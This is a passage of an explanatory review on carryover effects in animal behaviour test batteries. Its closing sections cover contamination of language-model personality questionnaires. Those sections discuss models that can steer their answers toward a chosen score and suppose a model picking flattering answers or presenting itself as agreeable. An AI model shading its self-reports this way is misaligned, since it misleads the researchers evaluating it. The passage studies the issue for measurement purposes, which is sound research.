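observed correlation = true correlation × √(V_activity / (V_activity + V_carryover))

V_activity is the variance of undisturbed activity, and V_carryover is the variance between animals in the fight's effect. In the table they are 125 and 225, which gives 0.60.

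Real correlations are weaker than 1, so they are easier to miss. If the true correlation is 0.4 and V_carryover is three times V_activity, the observed correlation is 0.2. A researcher needs about 47 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, but about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. Few of the studies in Bell's survey had close to 194 animals.

The link can vanish if defeat reduces activity most in the most aggressive fish. If A, B, C and D swam 5, 20, 30 and 35 metres less, they would cover 25, 20, 20 and 25 metres, and the correlation would be zero. Activity after a fight could also be repeatable in all these cases, because the fish whose activity drops most after a defeat may respond that way every time. The researcher would then be measuring sensitivity to defeat but calling it activity.

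Bell argues that a correlation caused by carryover isn't always a mistake. In nature, a male may have to look after his young soon after a fight, while his testosterone is still raised, and a biologist may want to know how the fight affects his care. This is reasonable as long as the researcher reports the time between tests. In the first example, it would be correct to say that aggressive fish swam farther an hour after a fight, but not that aggressive fish are more active in general.

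### Looking for carryover in cockroaches

Logue, Mishra and colleagues (2009), in *A behavioral syndrome linking courtship behavior toward males and females*, studied male hissing cockroaches in five situations, including competition with another male and an encounter with a female. If every male had met the rival first, the result of that contest might have affected how he behaved towards the female, much as in the fish example. The researchers therefore randomized the test order for their 70 cockroaches, left seven days between tests, and checked statistically for carryover. Only four of the 25 studies in Bell's survey made this check.

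Randomising the test order lets researchers check whether one test affects the next, because some males meet the female before the rival and others meet her afterwards. If courtship is weaker only in the males that have already met the rival, the earlier test is a likely cause. The link Logue and colleagues reported between courtship towards males and courtship towards females is therefore more convincing than it would have been if every male had been tested in the same order.

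The design still doesn't protect against every kind of carryover. Five tests can come in 120 different orders, so 70 cockroaches can't cover them all, and an effect that depends on a particular sequence of three tests would be almost impossible to detect. The week between tests should have reduced carryover. An earlier study of the same species is also somewhat reassuring, because it did not find that winning or losing affected a male's tendency to dominate later.

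### Experienced mice against inexperienced ones

Researchers can also look for carryover by comparing animals that have been through a battery with animals that have not. McIlwain, Merriweather and colleagues (2001) did this in *The use of behavioral test batteries*, using the eight tests their laboratory routinely gave to new strains of mice. The tests ran from least to most invasive, to limit the effect of earlier tests on later ones. The researchers compared male mice of the common C57BL/6J strain that took all eight tests with mice of the same age that took only one.

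In a second experiment, they gave a shorter battery in different orders to C57BL/6J mice and to males of another strain, 129S6. The table combines the results of both experiments, with details from *Behavior Testing in Rodents*:

| Test | Battery mice compared with inexperienced mice | Did the order of tests matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | Less active | No |
| Light/dark test | More anxious behaviour | Yes |
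| Rotarod (staying on a turning rod) | Performed better | Not reported |
| Hot plate (reacting to a heated surface) | Reacted sooner | Not reported |
| Acoustic startle (jumping at a loud noise) | Not reported | Only in C57BL/6J mice |
| Prepulse inhibition (startling less after a faint warning sound) | No significant difference | Only in C57BL/6J mice |
| Conditioned fear (fear of a signal or place linked to a shock) | No significant difference | No |

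Carryover is a plausible explanation for the hot plate result. The mice took that test last, after the conditioned fear and water maze tests, and earlier shocks may have made them quicker to react to pain.

The open field result is harder to explain. The open field comes first in the laboratory's battery, so if the experiment followed the usual order, the battery mice had not yet taken any of the other seven tests. In that case, the difference may have come from handling, some other difference in how the two groups lived, or chance. The second experiment found no effect of test order on open field results, which is another reason not to treat the difference as clear evidence of carryover.

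Comparing mice that have been through a test battery with inexperienced mice isn't enough to rule out an effect of earlier tests. In one strain, the two groups had about the same prepulse inhibition scores, but changing the order of the tests changed the scores. Several earlier tests may have had effects that cancelled out in the usual order but not in others.

Blokland, ten Oever and colleagues (2012), in *The use of a test battery assessing affective behavior in rats*, compared different orders of the open field, elevated zero maze and forced swim tests. In the forced swim test, the researcher puts a rat in a tank of water it can't climb out of and records how long it floats instead of swimming, usually as a sign of something like depression. Test order clearly affected behaviour in the forced swim test, had less effect in the open field and had the least effect in the zero maze. When rats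 repeated the same test, their behaviour changed in the forced swim test and the open field but not in the zero maze.

If the treatment and control groups both take the swim test last, the order affects both, and the comparison between them may still be valid. Comparing floating times from different laboratories is riskier, because one laboratory may give rats the swim test first and another may give it after two other tests.

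### Which tests tolerate repetition?

In *Test, rinse, repeat*, Cnops, Iyer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the effects of repeating rodent tests of anxiety, cognition and depression. They found that changing the interval between tests, the surroundings or the stimuli can remove much of the carryover, but that some tests still show strong effects of earlier testing, and that the strain of animal also matters.

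Individual experiments help to show which tests are most at risk. *A behavioral test battery for mouse models of Angelman syndrome* describes five tests that researchers repeated after four weeks with 15 ordinary mice and 15 mutants. The mutants have a genetic defect like the one behind Angelman syndrome, a human disorder that impairs movement. *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety* adds average scores from its three weekly rounds of anxiety tests. The table sets these results beside those of Blokland and colleagues and some others:

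| Test | Little change in the average | Clear change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Light/dark test | Rats and mice, time in the light over three weeks | Some change in the number of entries |
| Zero maze | Rats | Mice, after one daily trial or several weekly ones |
| Nest building | Mice after four weeks | |
| Rotarod | Mice after four weeks | Brain-injured rodents tested daily |
| Forced swim test | Mice after four weeks | Rats |
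| Plus maze | Undrugged rats in London | Rats and mice over three weeks |
| Open field | | Rats; mice after four weeks; rats and mice over three weeks |
| Marble burying | | Mice after four weeks |

The open field test has performed worst, as it did with the piglets. The light/dark test performed best of the three anxiety tests repeated over three weeks, and it was also the most repeatable on most measures.

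Studies of the forced swim test disagree, and it is hard to know why because they differ in both species and design. Four weeks may be long enough for mice to recover, or rats may remember the tank for longer. Earlier testing also affects the zero maze more than the experiment with rats suggests. Tucker and McCabe's mice eventually spent less time in the open, and *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* cites practice effects in both the zero maze and the hot plate test.

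According to the same review, brain-injured animals recovered some of their ability on the rotarod when researchers tested them daily, but not when the tests were weekly. The daily testing may have worked as physiotherapy and so changed the ability it was supposed to measure.

### Why one reassuring result is not enough

McIlwain and colleagues found that both experience of other tests and the order of testing affected results in the light/dark test. Evidence that the test tolerates repetition doesn't show that it can go anywhere in a battery, because repeating a test is a different experiment from preceding it with a different test. Even the three-week study mixed the two, because each animal took the other tests between one light/dark test and the next.

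In a battery of five tests, there are 20 possible effects of one test on another, counting each direction separately. Showing that the open field does not affect the zero maze leaves 19 of them unexamined, including the effect of the zero maze on the open field. It also leaves out effects that appear only after several tests in a row.

Test order may affect one strain but not another. It changed startle and prepulse inhibition in C57BL/6J mice but not in 129S6 mice. A laboratory that had checked only the 129S6 mice could have approved an order that distorts the results for C57BL/6J. In a comparison of temperament between strains, carryover that affects only one strain can create a false difference or hide a real one.

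Repeating a battery can hide a difference between groups, as happened with marble burying. In this test, the researcher leaves a mouse for half an hour in a cage with 20 marbles and counts how many it buries. Across eight experiments, ordinary mice buried about 11 on average and Angelman mutants about 4. Of the five tests in the battery, this one needed the fewest mice to reveal the difference, yet it was the only one in which the groups no longer differed significantly when researchers repeated the battery. With 15 mice in each group, some difference may well have remained undetected.

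Most of these experiments also compare only group averages, which can stay the same while individuals change. If an earlier test makes half the animals 20 seconds slower to approach an object and the other half 20 seconds faster, the carryover has a variance of 400. If the original approach times also had a variance of 400, and the carryover is unrelated to them, a true correlation of 0.5 between approach time and another behaviour falls to about 0.35.

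The effect of one test on the next is a particular problem for temperament research that relies on results from inbred mice. Mice of the same strain are almost genetically identical, but even they can differ in whether repeated testing makes them calmer or more anxious. Wild chipmunks or goats in a mixed herd differ in their genes and past experience, so they may vary more in how an earlier test affects them. A battery that works well for one strain of mouse could therefore distort the correlations between traits in these animals.

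## Choosing the order and spacing of tests

Because one test can change the results of the next, an effect called carryover, researchers have to decide whether all their animals should take the tests in the same order. In 2010 Ned Dochtermann argued against a single fixed order, because carryover could then strengthen or weaken the correlations between behaviours. He favoured balanced sequences, in which animals take the tests in different, carefully chosen orders, so that researchers can estimate the carryover and correct for it. In 2012, however, Bell argued that varying the order helps only when a study is large enough to estimate these effects, and that a fixed order is often better for comparing individuals.

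### What a random order can and cannot fix

Bell uses the example of an experiment on salamander larvae. The researchers measured each larva's activity with and without the smell of a predatory fish in the water, in random order. Suppose an undisturbed larva swims 10 metres, a larva that smells the fish swims 6, and a larva that smelled the fish earlier still swims only 8:

| Order of the tests | Metres with the smell | Metres without it | Apparent effect of the smell |
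|---|---|---|---|
| Smell first | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Smell second | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Half the larvae in each order | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The smell's true effect on swimming distance is 4 metres. If every larva meets the smell first, the measured effect is only 2 metres. Randomizing the order brings the estimate to 3 metres, which is closer but still wrong. To correct it, the researcher has to compare larvae that met the smell first with those that met it second. Larvae swim 10 metres without the smell if that is their first test and 8 if it is their second, so the carryover is 2 metres. Bell stresses that randomizing does not correct for carryover unless researchers also make this comparison.

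Now suppose the researcher wants to compare individuals, and the larvae are all alike. With a random order, the larvae that met the smell first swim 8 metres in the test without it and the others swim 10, so they seem to differ. If they all meet the smell first, they all swim 8 metres. This underestimates their normal activity, but the researcher correctly concludes that the larvae do not differ. A fixed order has this advantage because every animal starts each test with the same experience of the earlier ones.

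The advantage disappears if the earlier test affects some animals much more than others, because this uneven effect can create or hide a correlation, as in the examples of fish that lost a fight. With a fixed order, the researcher also cannot check for this, because no animal took the tests in a different order.

A study of averages needs equal carryover from each test, whereas a study of individuals needs equal carryover in each animal. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from a statistics course, explains that in an experiment with two treatments and two orders, carryover distorts the comparison only if one treatment has more of it than the other. The average in the salamander example was wrong because the fish smell has a lasting effect and clean water has none.

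### Carryover as a subject of study, and the most disruptive test

A fixed order also suits researchers who want to study carryover itself. Bell considers this a legitimate aim because even an effect that lasts minutes can matter for survival or breeding. It makes less sense for most laboratory batteries, because few wild animals encounter an unfamiliar man-made object an hour after a fight.

Bell suggests a compromise for researchers who want to avoid carryover but have too few animals to estimate it. They can run the tests in a fixed order, with the test that has the longest-lasting effects at the end. For example, if a predator disturbs fish for longer than a rival does, the fish should meet the rival first.

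This advice is sensible for a single round of tests. If the researcher repeats the battery a month later, however, the predator test at the end of the first round comes before everything in the second. The researcher also needs to know which test is the most disruptive, and stress hormones are an imperfect guide, since experienced mice can behave differently in the plus maze after their hormones have returned to normal. The last test is also exposed to carryover from all the others. The forced swim test is an obvious candidate for last place, but it was the most sensitive to test order in the rats that Blokland and colleagues tested, so putting it last protects the other scores but puts its own at risk.

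### Forty animals and 24 orders

Four tests can be run in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Bell points out that with 40 animals, a typical number for these studies, each order would get only one or two, so researchers could detect only very large carryover effects.

A Williams design, which takes its name from the statistician E. J. Williams, needs only four orders. With 40 animals, that gives ten per order:

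| Group | First test | Second test | Third test | Fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every test directly follows every other test exactly once. Test B, for example, directly follows A in group 1, D in group 3 and C in group 4, and comes first in group 2. Each test also appears once in each position.

MRC CBU's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* explains how to build such squares. For four tests, the researcher writes ABCD and its rotations BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then swaps the last two letters of each. An odd number of tests requires twice as many orders as tests, so five tests require ten orders, and a sample of 40 would have four animals per order.

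The square balances only the effect of the immediately preceding test. Test A comes two places before B in group 4 and two places before D in group 1, but never two places before C. If A is a fight and its effects last through the next two tests, it will affect B and D in two groups each but C in only one.

A battery of different tests also makes it harder to separate the effect of an earlier test from the effect of age. In a drug trial that measures blood pressure after each of four drugs, researchers can use all the measurements together to estimate how blood pressure changes over the trial. But four temperament tests usually have four different measures, and age may affect each one differently. In the square above, B follows A only in second place and follows C only in fourth place. If the animals score lower on B after C, the cause could be test C or their greater age.

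A second square, with the orders ADBC, BACD, CBDA and DCAB, partly solves this because B comes fourth when it follows A and second when it follows C. Dividing 40 animals between the two squares leaves only five per order, but ten animals still take B straight after A.

The same kind of pooling makes a fully random order more useful than Bell's figure of one or two animals suggests. B comes straight after A in six of the 24 orders, so a researcher testing whether A affects B can expect about ten such animals out of 40. The Williams design guarantees ten, while a random draw might give six or fourteen.

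Comparing the ten animals with the other 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting carryover only if it shifts the average by about one standard deviation. Detecting a shift half that size takes about 170 animals in total. Bell is therefore right that most studies of this size can't correct for carryover reliably, whichever orders they use. But Dochtermann also called for larger samples, so the two disagree less than they seem to. His approach is better for a study with a few hundred animals, and hers is more realistic for one with 40 animals and four tests.

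Neither square allows for an animal taking the same test twice. Brooks's *Counterbalancing for Serial Order Carryover Effects in Experimental Condition Orders* describes a method for building balanced sequences in which a condition can occur several times and can even follow itself. The method treats each condition as a point in a network and a sequence of tests as a route from point to point.

### What researchers actually do

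Bell surveyed 25 studies that she found in April 2012 in two journals, *Animal Behaviour* and *Behavioral Ecology*, so her figures describe practice around that time. Seventeen studies used a fixed order, six used a random one and two used a haphazard one. Four of the six studies with a random order tested for carryover, and none of the others did. Only Martin and Réale's chipmunk study also tested for a period effect, by taking the date into account.

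A newer survey, *Measuring Personality in Wild Small Mammals* (Savazza, Merz and Mortelliti, 2026), reviewed 133 papers on 54 species, published up to the end of 2023. It does not count how many studies used a fixed or random order, but it describes a common procedure in which the order is fixed. Researchers put a squirrel or chipmunk in an open-field arena, and as soon as that test ends they slide back a panel to reveal a mirror. They use the animal's reaction to its reflection to measure aggressiveness or sociability. Because there is no time to recover between the tests, an animal frightened by the first may still be frightened when it sees the mirror.

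The review also found that a quarter of the studies did not measure repeatability, so the researchers had no direct evidence that the behaviour they recorded was stable, whatever order they ran the tests in.

### Waiting longer

More than half of the studies that Savazza and colleagues reviewed repeated their tests after a week. To avoid habituation, they recommend waiting at least a month for small mammals and scaling the interval to the animal's lifespan. A month gives habituation more time to fade, but lifespan is a questionable guide because a short-lived animal does not necessarily forget faster.

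Longer gaps also have drawbacks. Bell notes that they make period effects more likely, because the animals grow and the seasons change. If a researcher left a month between all tests, two rounds of a four-test battery would take seven months, and many wild voles would die before the end. Even a long gap may not prevent carryover when an animal learns about a predator from a single encounter.

For wild animals in captivity, waiting between tests can change behaviour. Kluen et al. cite a foraging experiment in which wild-caught chaffinches that had spent longer in captivity before the tests were less successful at completing them. A researcher who kept birds for an extra month to let them forget the first test might therefore find new differences in behaviour that are unrelated to that test.

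Randomly assigning half the animals to a one-week gap between tests and half to a four-week gap is more informative than using one interval for all of them, which can't show whether the gap was long enough. If goats approach a cone 20 seconds faster in the second test after one week but only 5 seconds faster after four, forgetting is a better explanation than growth, because growth would normally produce a larger change after the longer gap.

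### Changing the setting or the object

Cnops and colleagues list changing the surroundings as one way to reduce carryover in rodents. However, the new surroundings are also unfamiliar to the animal. A goat that hesitates in front of a cone in a strange pen may be reacting to the cone, the pen or both. Testing some goats in the new pen without a cone would help to separate the two effects.

A different object avoids repeating the first one, but the objects may not be equally alarming. Researchers can deal with this by giving half the animals the objects in the opposite order. Here are some made-up averages for two groups of goats:

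| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Cone, 40 seconds | Ball, 20 seconds |
| Group 2 | Ball, 30 seconds | Cone, 30 seconds |

If the researcher had tested only group 1, the goats would seem to have become 20 seconds faster, but with only group 2, they would seem not to have changed. Together, the two groups averaged 35 seconds in the first test and 25 in the second, a drop of 10 seconds. They also averaged 35 seconds for the cone and 25 for the ball, so the cone delayed them 10 seconds longer than the ball did.

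This calculation assumes that meeting the cone first affects the second test as much as meeting the ball first does. A very frightening cone could break that assumption by making the goats more wary of the ball. Reversing the order for half the animals also can't show whether a particular goat dislikes cones, because each goat meets each object only once. Finding that out would take several objects of each kind.

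Bell considers giving each animal every test several times in random order, so that carryover averages out. She points out that this increases variation within individuals, making links between behaviours harder to detect, and that the animals may habituate, a serious drawback in a test of novelty.

### Comparing tested animals with untested ones

Including trial number in the statistical model removes a change that all the animals share, but doesn't show whether the first test or the passing of time caused it. A comparison group of untested goats of the same age can separate the two explanations. These goats grow up alongside the others but meet their first object on the day of the others' second test. If they take as long as the others did in their first test a month earlier, age and season probably had little effect. If they are as fast as the others are in their second test, the first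 test probably made little difference.

The comparison is less reliable if the groups differ in age, sex or handling. For example, if the tested goats have been carried to a test pen four times and the others never have, the comparison shows the effect of the whole experience, not just the tests.

Comparing previously tested animals with untested ones shows only the average effect of earlier testing. It can't show how much the first test changed any one animal, because no goat can be in both groups. A larger spread of scores in the tested group would suggest, but not prove, that the effect varied between animals.

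### The EthoCRED criteria

*EthoCRED*, a framework for judging studies of pollutants and behaviour, includes several of these concerns in its questions for reviewers. A group of 35 experts drew up its 29 criteria for reliability. One criterion is whether researchers who repeated the same test on the same animals accounted for habituation, and the framework's reporting recommendations include a matching item.

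Under this criterion, habituation does not by itself make a study unreliable. Researchers should test how behaviour changes across trials in relation to the treatment, allow for habituation when they interpret the results, or both. The treatment matters because a pollutant could alter the rate of habituation. Suppose a pollutant impairs memory in fish. In the second test, the unexposed fish recognise the object and approach it quickly, while the exposed fish treat it as new. The researcher might mistake this memory impairment for timidity.

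*EthoCRED* accepts either a fixed or a random order for different tests and refers readers to Bell for the arguments. But it considers a study unreliable if the order differs systematically between treatment groups without a good reason. It also calls for enough recovery time between trials, unless rapid retesting is part of the aim, and leaves the length to expert judgement.

These minimum standards are reasonable for comparing groups, but a study of temperament needs more. A paper could satisfy the habituation criterion by briefly discussing the problem, without any new data. Even a proper test for changes in the average score could miss a change in what the score measures, as happened with the undrugged rats in the plus maze.

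### A novel object test repeated within a battery

Suppose a researcher has 120 young goats and wants to know whether differences in their response to novelty last for a month. The test battery also includes an activity test, a meeting with an unfamiliar goat, and a few minutes alone.

The researcher first chooses two objects, such as a traffic cone and a medicine ball, and tries them on goats outside the main study. Savazza and colleagues recommend comparing a novel object with a familiar one and with a natural item that does not occur in the study area, to check that the animals react to novelty and not to objects in general. The trial should also show whether goats used to the cone still react to the ball.

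All 120 goats then learn to feed alone in the test pen, so that only the object will be new. The researcher records their sex, age and rearing history and randomly divides them into four groups of 30, balanced for these characteristics. On day 29, half of each group are tested with the cone and half with the ball. Goats that also have a test on day 1 get the other object then. The others spend the same time in the pen on day 1 with only their food.

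The table shows the schedule and invented averages for the time the goats take to approach the object on day 29. The goats tested on day 1 averaged 60 seconds that day.

| Group | Day 1 | Days 8 and 15 | Day 29 | Average on day 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery | Object | Activity test, then unfamiliar goat | Object | 30 seconds |
| Object tests only | Object | No tests | Object | 38 seconds |
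| Other tests only | No object | Activity test, then unfamiliar goat | Object | 44 seconds |
| Untested | No object | No tests | Object | 52 seconds |

The tests on days 8 and 15 come in a fixed order because the researcher wants to compare individuals. Separation from the herd is probably the most upsetting test for a goat, so all the goats take it on day 36, when it can no longer affect the other scores. The person who scores the videos does not know which group each goat belongs to.

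Goats that took the full battery became 30 seconds faster between day 1 and day 29. Previously untested goats took 52 seconds in their first test on day 29 instead of 60, which suggests that 8 of the 30 seconds came from age, season or other changes over the month. A researcher who had tested only the full-battery group might have attributed these 8 seconds to habituation too. The activity test and the unfamiliar goat account for another 8 seconds, because goats that had taken those tests were faster by that amount both among goats that had already taken the object test (30 seconds against 38) and among those that had not (44 against 52). The remaining 14 seconds are the effect of the first object test. Since the goats met a different object the second time, they may have generalized from one object to the other, or learned that strange things in this pen are harmless.

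To see whether the goats' differences lasted, the researcher correlates the scores from day 1 and day 29 for the 60 goats that took both object tests, allowing for group and object. Timing each goat's approach to its food without an object on the day before each test helps to check that the correlation reflects more than general caution or a poor appetite. If the true correlation is 0.47, the average that Takola and colleagues found, 60 goats would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.65.

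If approach times have a standard deviation of 27 seconds, the study of 120 goats has about an 80% chance of detecting the 14-second effect of the first object test, but only a little more than a one in three chance of detecting the 8-second effect of the other tests. The researcher would need a larger study to find out whether those tests also changed the goats' rank order. Detecting a drop in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 would take about 110 goats in each of the two groups that met an object twice.

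With only 40 goats, the researcher could put 30 through the full battery and keep 10 untested until day 29. She could still separate the 8 seconds due to age and season from the 22 due to testing, though not very precisely. She could not tell how much of the 22 seconds came from the first object and how much from the other tests.

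## Language models that have already met the test

The researcher with 120 goats can record each animal's history and leave some goats untested until the last day. Researchers who give a language model a personality questionnaire can rarely do either, because developers seldom publish their training data and researchers can't simply remove the questionnaire from a model that has already been trained on it.

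Well-known questionnaires appear on the internet in several forms. For example, papers and websites print "I see myself as someone who is reserved", an item from a short version of the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scoring keys assign the item to extraversion and reverse it, so someone who strongly agrees gets 1 point instead of 5. Completed questionnaires show how particular people answered, and articles discuss what a high score means. Researchers have also been publishing language models' scores since at least 2022, so a new model's training data may include older models' results.

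A model trained on this material might be able to recite the item, name the trait it measures, score an answer correctly, or pick the answer that produces a particular score. It could have any of these abilities without the others. People can easily tell that the item about being reserved is about extraversion the first time they read it, and they may answer every question honestly even if they know the whole scoring key.

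### What 21 models could do

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested these abilities separately in 21 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and GLM families. They used four questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory; the Portrait Values Questionnaire, on personal values such as security and achievement; the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on what people consider morally important; and the Short Dark Triad, on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They ran every task three times and averaged the results.

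To test recall, they gave a model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asked for the exact wording. A program then turned the model's text and the real item into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, a and b, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

This score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. In another recall task, the model was given an item with its most important word missing and had to supply that word.

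For the traits, the researchers gave the model an item and a list of traits, and it chose the one the item measures. They scored this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong assignments and missed items. For the scoring key, they gave the model an item, its trait and the possible answers, and it stated how many points each answer earns. In the final task, the model chose the answer that would produce a target score (the lowest, middle or highest). The researchers scored these last two tasks by the average error in points.

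Here are some of the results for the Big Five Inventory:

| | Recited wording (similarity) | Missing word (share correct) | Trait (F1) | Scoring key (error) | Target score (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
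| For comparison | 0.32 (description of the trait) | 0.16 (weak models) | 0.20 (guessing) | 1.60 (guessing) | 1.73 (guessing) |

GPT-5's training data almost certainly included this questionnaire. Another language model rated how closely the items GPT-5 recited matched the originals on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 5.74. Most of the other models seem to have made items up, since 16 of the 21 averaged below 2. Across all four questionnaires, the average similarity was 0.31, and a general description of the trait was about as similar to the real items, at 0.32.

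But a model may recite the items poorly even if they were in its training data. The task asks for each item by number, so a model that had memorized all 44 in the wrong order would get a low score. Some models also refused to answer, perhaps because they hadn't memorized the item or because their developers discourage them from reproducing published text, and the similarity scores exclude refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire but refused 97% of the time, so that score is based on three answers out of 96.

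The abilities also came apart. GPT-4.1 mini could hardly recite anything, but it assigned nearly every item to the right trait and scored the answers almost perfectly. Even so, it missed its target by 0.69 points on average. Qwen3 235B had the opposite pattern, because it made many mistakes with the scoring key and still hit every target. (Its results on the key varied a lot between runs, but they were well short of perfect.)

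Han and colleagues expected models that had memorised the wording and scoring to be able to steer towards a target score. Qwen3's results suggest that a model can do so without memorising either. The prompt names the trait, lists the answers and includes a reminder to reverse the scoring where necessary. To get 5 for extraversion on the item about being reserved, a model only has to work out that an extravert would disagree. GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, which can reason step by step before answering, came closest to their targets, so the task may measure reasoning more than memory.

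### Memory or good guessing?

The same doubt applies to the average F1 of 0.94 for matching items to traits. Han and colleagues compare it with random guessing, but a model that understands English does not guess at random. *GenPT* (2026) uses a better standard to examine whether models have met classic projective tests, in which a person interprets an ambiguous picture. A model's answers count as evidence of exposure if they contain more than one would expect from an intelligent person who had never seen the picture. Stating which card in a published set the picture comes from meets that standard. Saying yes to "Have you seen this picture?" is much weaker evidence, because a model may agree with the suggestion. *GenPT* reports strong evidence of contamination in all three kinds of question, which covered the origin of the pictures, their standard interpretations and how psychologists score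 the responses.

By this standard, the missing-word task is informative when the rest of the item offers few clues. GPT-5's 84% on the Big Five Inventory is impressive because thousands of words could follow "someone who is". Items in the Portrait Values Questionnaire offer more clues because they describe a person's goals. Models found 57% of its missing words, compared with 31% to 35% for the other questionnaires, but even weak models found about 41%. Han and colleagues take a success rate of 50% to mean that a model knows the wording of half the items, without accounting for words it could have guessed. Models may also complete a text word for word without explicit training on it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which deals with false alarms and misses in tests that show a model part of a text, cites research by Ken Liu and colleagues on this problem.

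Researchers can allow for guessing by including similar items that nobody has published. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used this control with descriptions of places, showing each model an original description among altered versions. Picking at random would find the original 25% of the time. GPT-6 Luna rated the original as the most likely version for 47.2% of the published descriptions and 47.2% of the unpublished ones, so its preference must have had a cause other than memory, perhaps that the altered versions read less smoothly. Jev-1.14's figures were 38.5% and 31.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

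Han and colleagues had no such control, which weakens their comparisons between questionnaires. They found stronger signs of contamination for the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and note that other papers cite these two more often. The wording the models recited doesn't fit this explanation well, though it is plausible. Their versions of the Portrait Values items were slightly less similar to the originals than a general description was (0.37 against 0.41), while for the Short Dark Triad, the least cited questionnaire, they were slightly more similar (0.24 against 0.19).

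They also suggest that larger models are more contaminated. This holds for the GPT-5 models, but the largest Qwen and Llama models made more scoring errors than the smaller ones in their families. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.25 points on the Big Five Inventory, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the scoring direction of every item would give an error of 2.4 points, so the model may have made that mistake consistently.

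### Do models use what they know?

None of the tasks asked a model to describe itself in the usual way. The study therefore shows that many models understand these questionnaires and can aim for a score when asked, but not that they do so unprompted. Han and colleagues leave that question to later research.

Exposure can change results in tests of ability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 questions shared a run of 13 words with the training material. Removing those questions changed the scores of differently trained versions of a model by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. *CoEval* (2026) describes a case in which a tiny model that had memorised a test ranked above one of the most capable models available.

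The effect of exposure on a personality score is harder to predict, because there is no correct answer to memorise. A model might repeat answers that were common in its training data, imitate the profile that papers have reported for language models, or choose the most flattering answers. A flattering profile is weak evidence of contamination, because a model can choose "helpful" over "lazy" without having seen the scoring key.

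An experiment could settle the matter for a particular model. Suppose researchers take a model that has had little contact with a questionnaire, and train one copy on text that includes the items and the scoring key and another copy on similar text without them. Both copies then rate themselves on the published items and on new items for the same trait. Here are invented averages for agreeableness:

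| | Published items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained with the questionnaire | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copy trained without it | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The published items receive ratings 0.1 points higher than the new ones even without exposure, perhaps because of their wording. Exposure adds another 0.3 points. If the researchers had tested only the first copy, they would have attributed the whole 0.4-point difference to contamination.

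The new items are a good control only if exposure doesn't change the scores on them too. Suppose the first copy had learned to present itself as agreeable on any questionnaire, and averaged 4.6 on the published items and 4.5 on the new ones. The gap between published and new items would be the same in both copies, and only a comparison with the untrained copy would show that exposure had raised the scores. Researchers can't usually make that comparison for a commercial model, but they can for models whose developers let anyone download and retrain them.

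### Rewording the items

Many researchers would rather prevent the problem than measure it. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the items of five personality questionnaires, changing each sentence's structure but keeping its purpose. They calculated the cosine similarity between the old and new versions and rewrote any item that scored below 0.7, with a person supervising as needed. They gave the questions in random order, ten at a time, to two OpenAI models and three small Llama models, and repeated this 100 times.

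The models generally scored as agreeable and emotionally stable. Bhandari and colleagues did not report scores for the original wording, so readers cannot tell whether there was any contamination or whether the rewording removed it.

The five models they tested scored between 3.0 and 3.4 for neuroticism on the reworded Big Five Inventory, but between 1.6 and 2.6 on a reworded 20-item questionnaire. Both scales run from 1 to 5. The questionnaires may measure neuroticism differently, or the rewording may have changed one more than the other. Results from the original wording might have helped to explain the difference.

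The threshold of 0.7 guards against paraphrases that stray too far from the original, but there is no upper limit. A version that changes one unimportant word would pass, and a model that had memorised the original would probably treat the two alike. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that an item still measures the same thing. Programs that measure similarity often rate a sentence and its negation as similar, although the scoring would have to be reversed. Changing "I sometimes worry" to "I worry constantly" keeps the topic but would lower most people's ratings. A threshold of 0.7 can also be stricter in one program than in another, because different programs give different similarities for the same two sentences.

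Deciding how far to reword an item is much like choosing a second object to test a goat with, but rewording is less promising. Turning a playset by 90 degrees was enough to bring back the horses' reaction, whereas a reworded item about enjoying parties is still obviously about extraversion. Rewording can make it harder for a model to match an item to a memorised sentence, but it can't hide which trait the item measures or which answer would earn a high score. An item that did hide these would probably no longer measure the trait.

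Rewording is useful for checking how much the exact words matter. If a model's extraversion score falls from 4.5 to 3.2 when the questions are reworded, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to how it behaves in general. Testing several paraphrases of each item would show whether the original wording gives an unusual score or the scores vary with every change of wording. Psychologists designed the test for people, so people would also need to answer the paraphrases to establish whether the new wording measures the same trait in them.

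### Writing new items

New items guard against prior exposure better than paraphrases do, because their wording can't have been in the training data if they were written after training. *CoEval* describes a system that generates new questions for each test of ability. It reports that 400 of these questions shared no run of 13 words with 491 questions from five well-known public tests.

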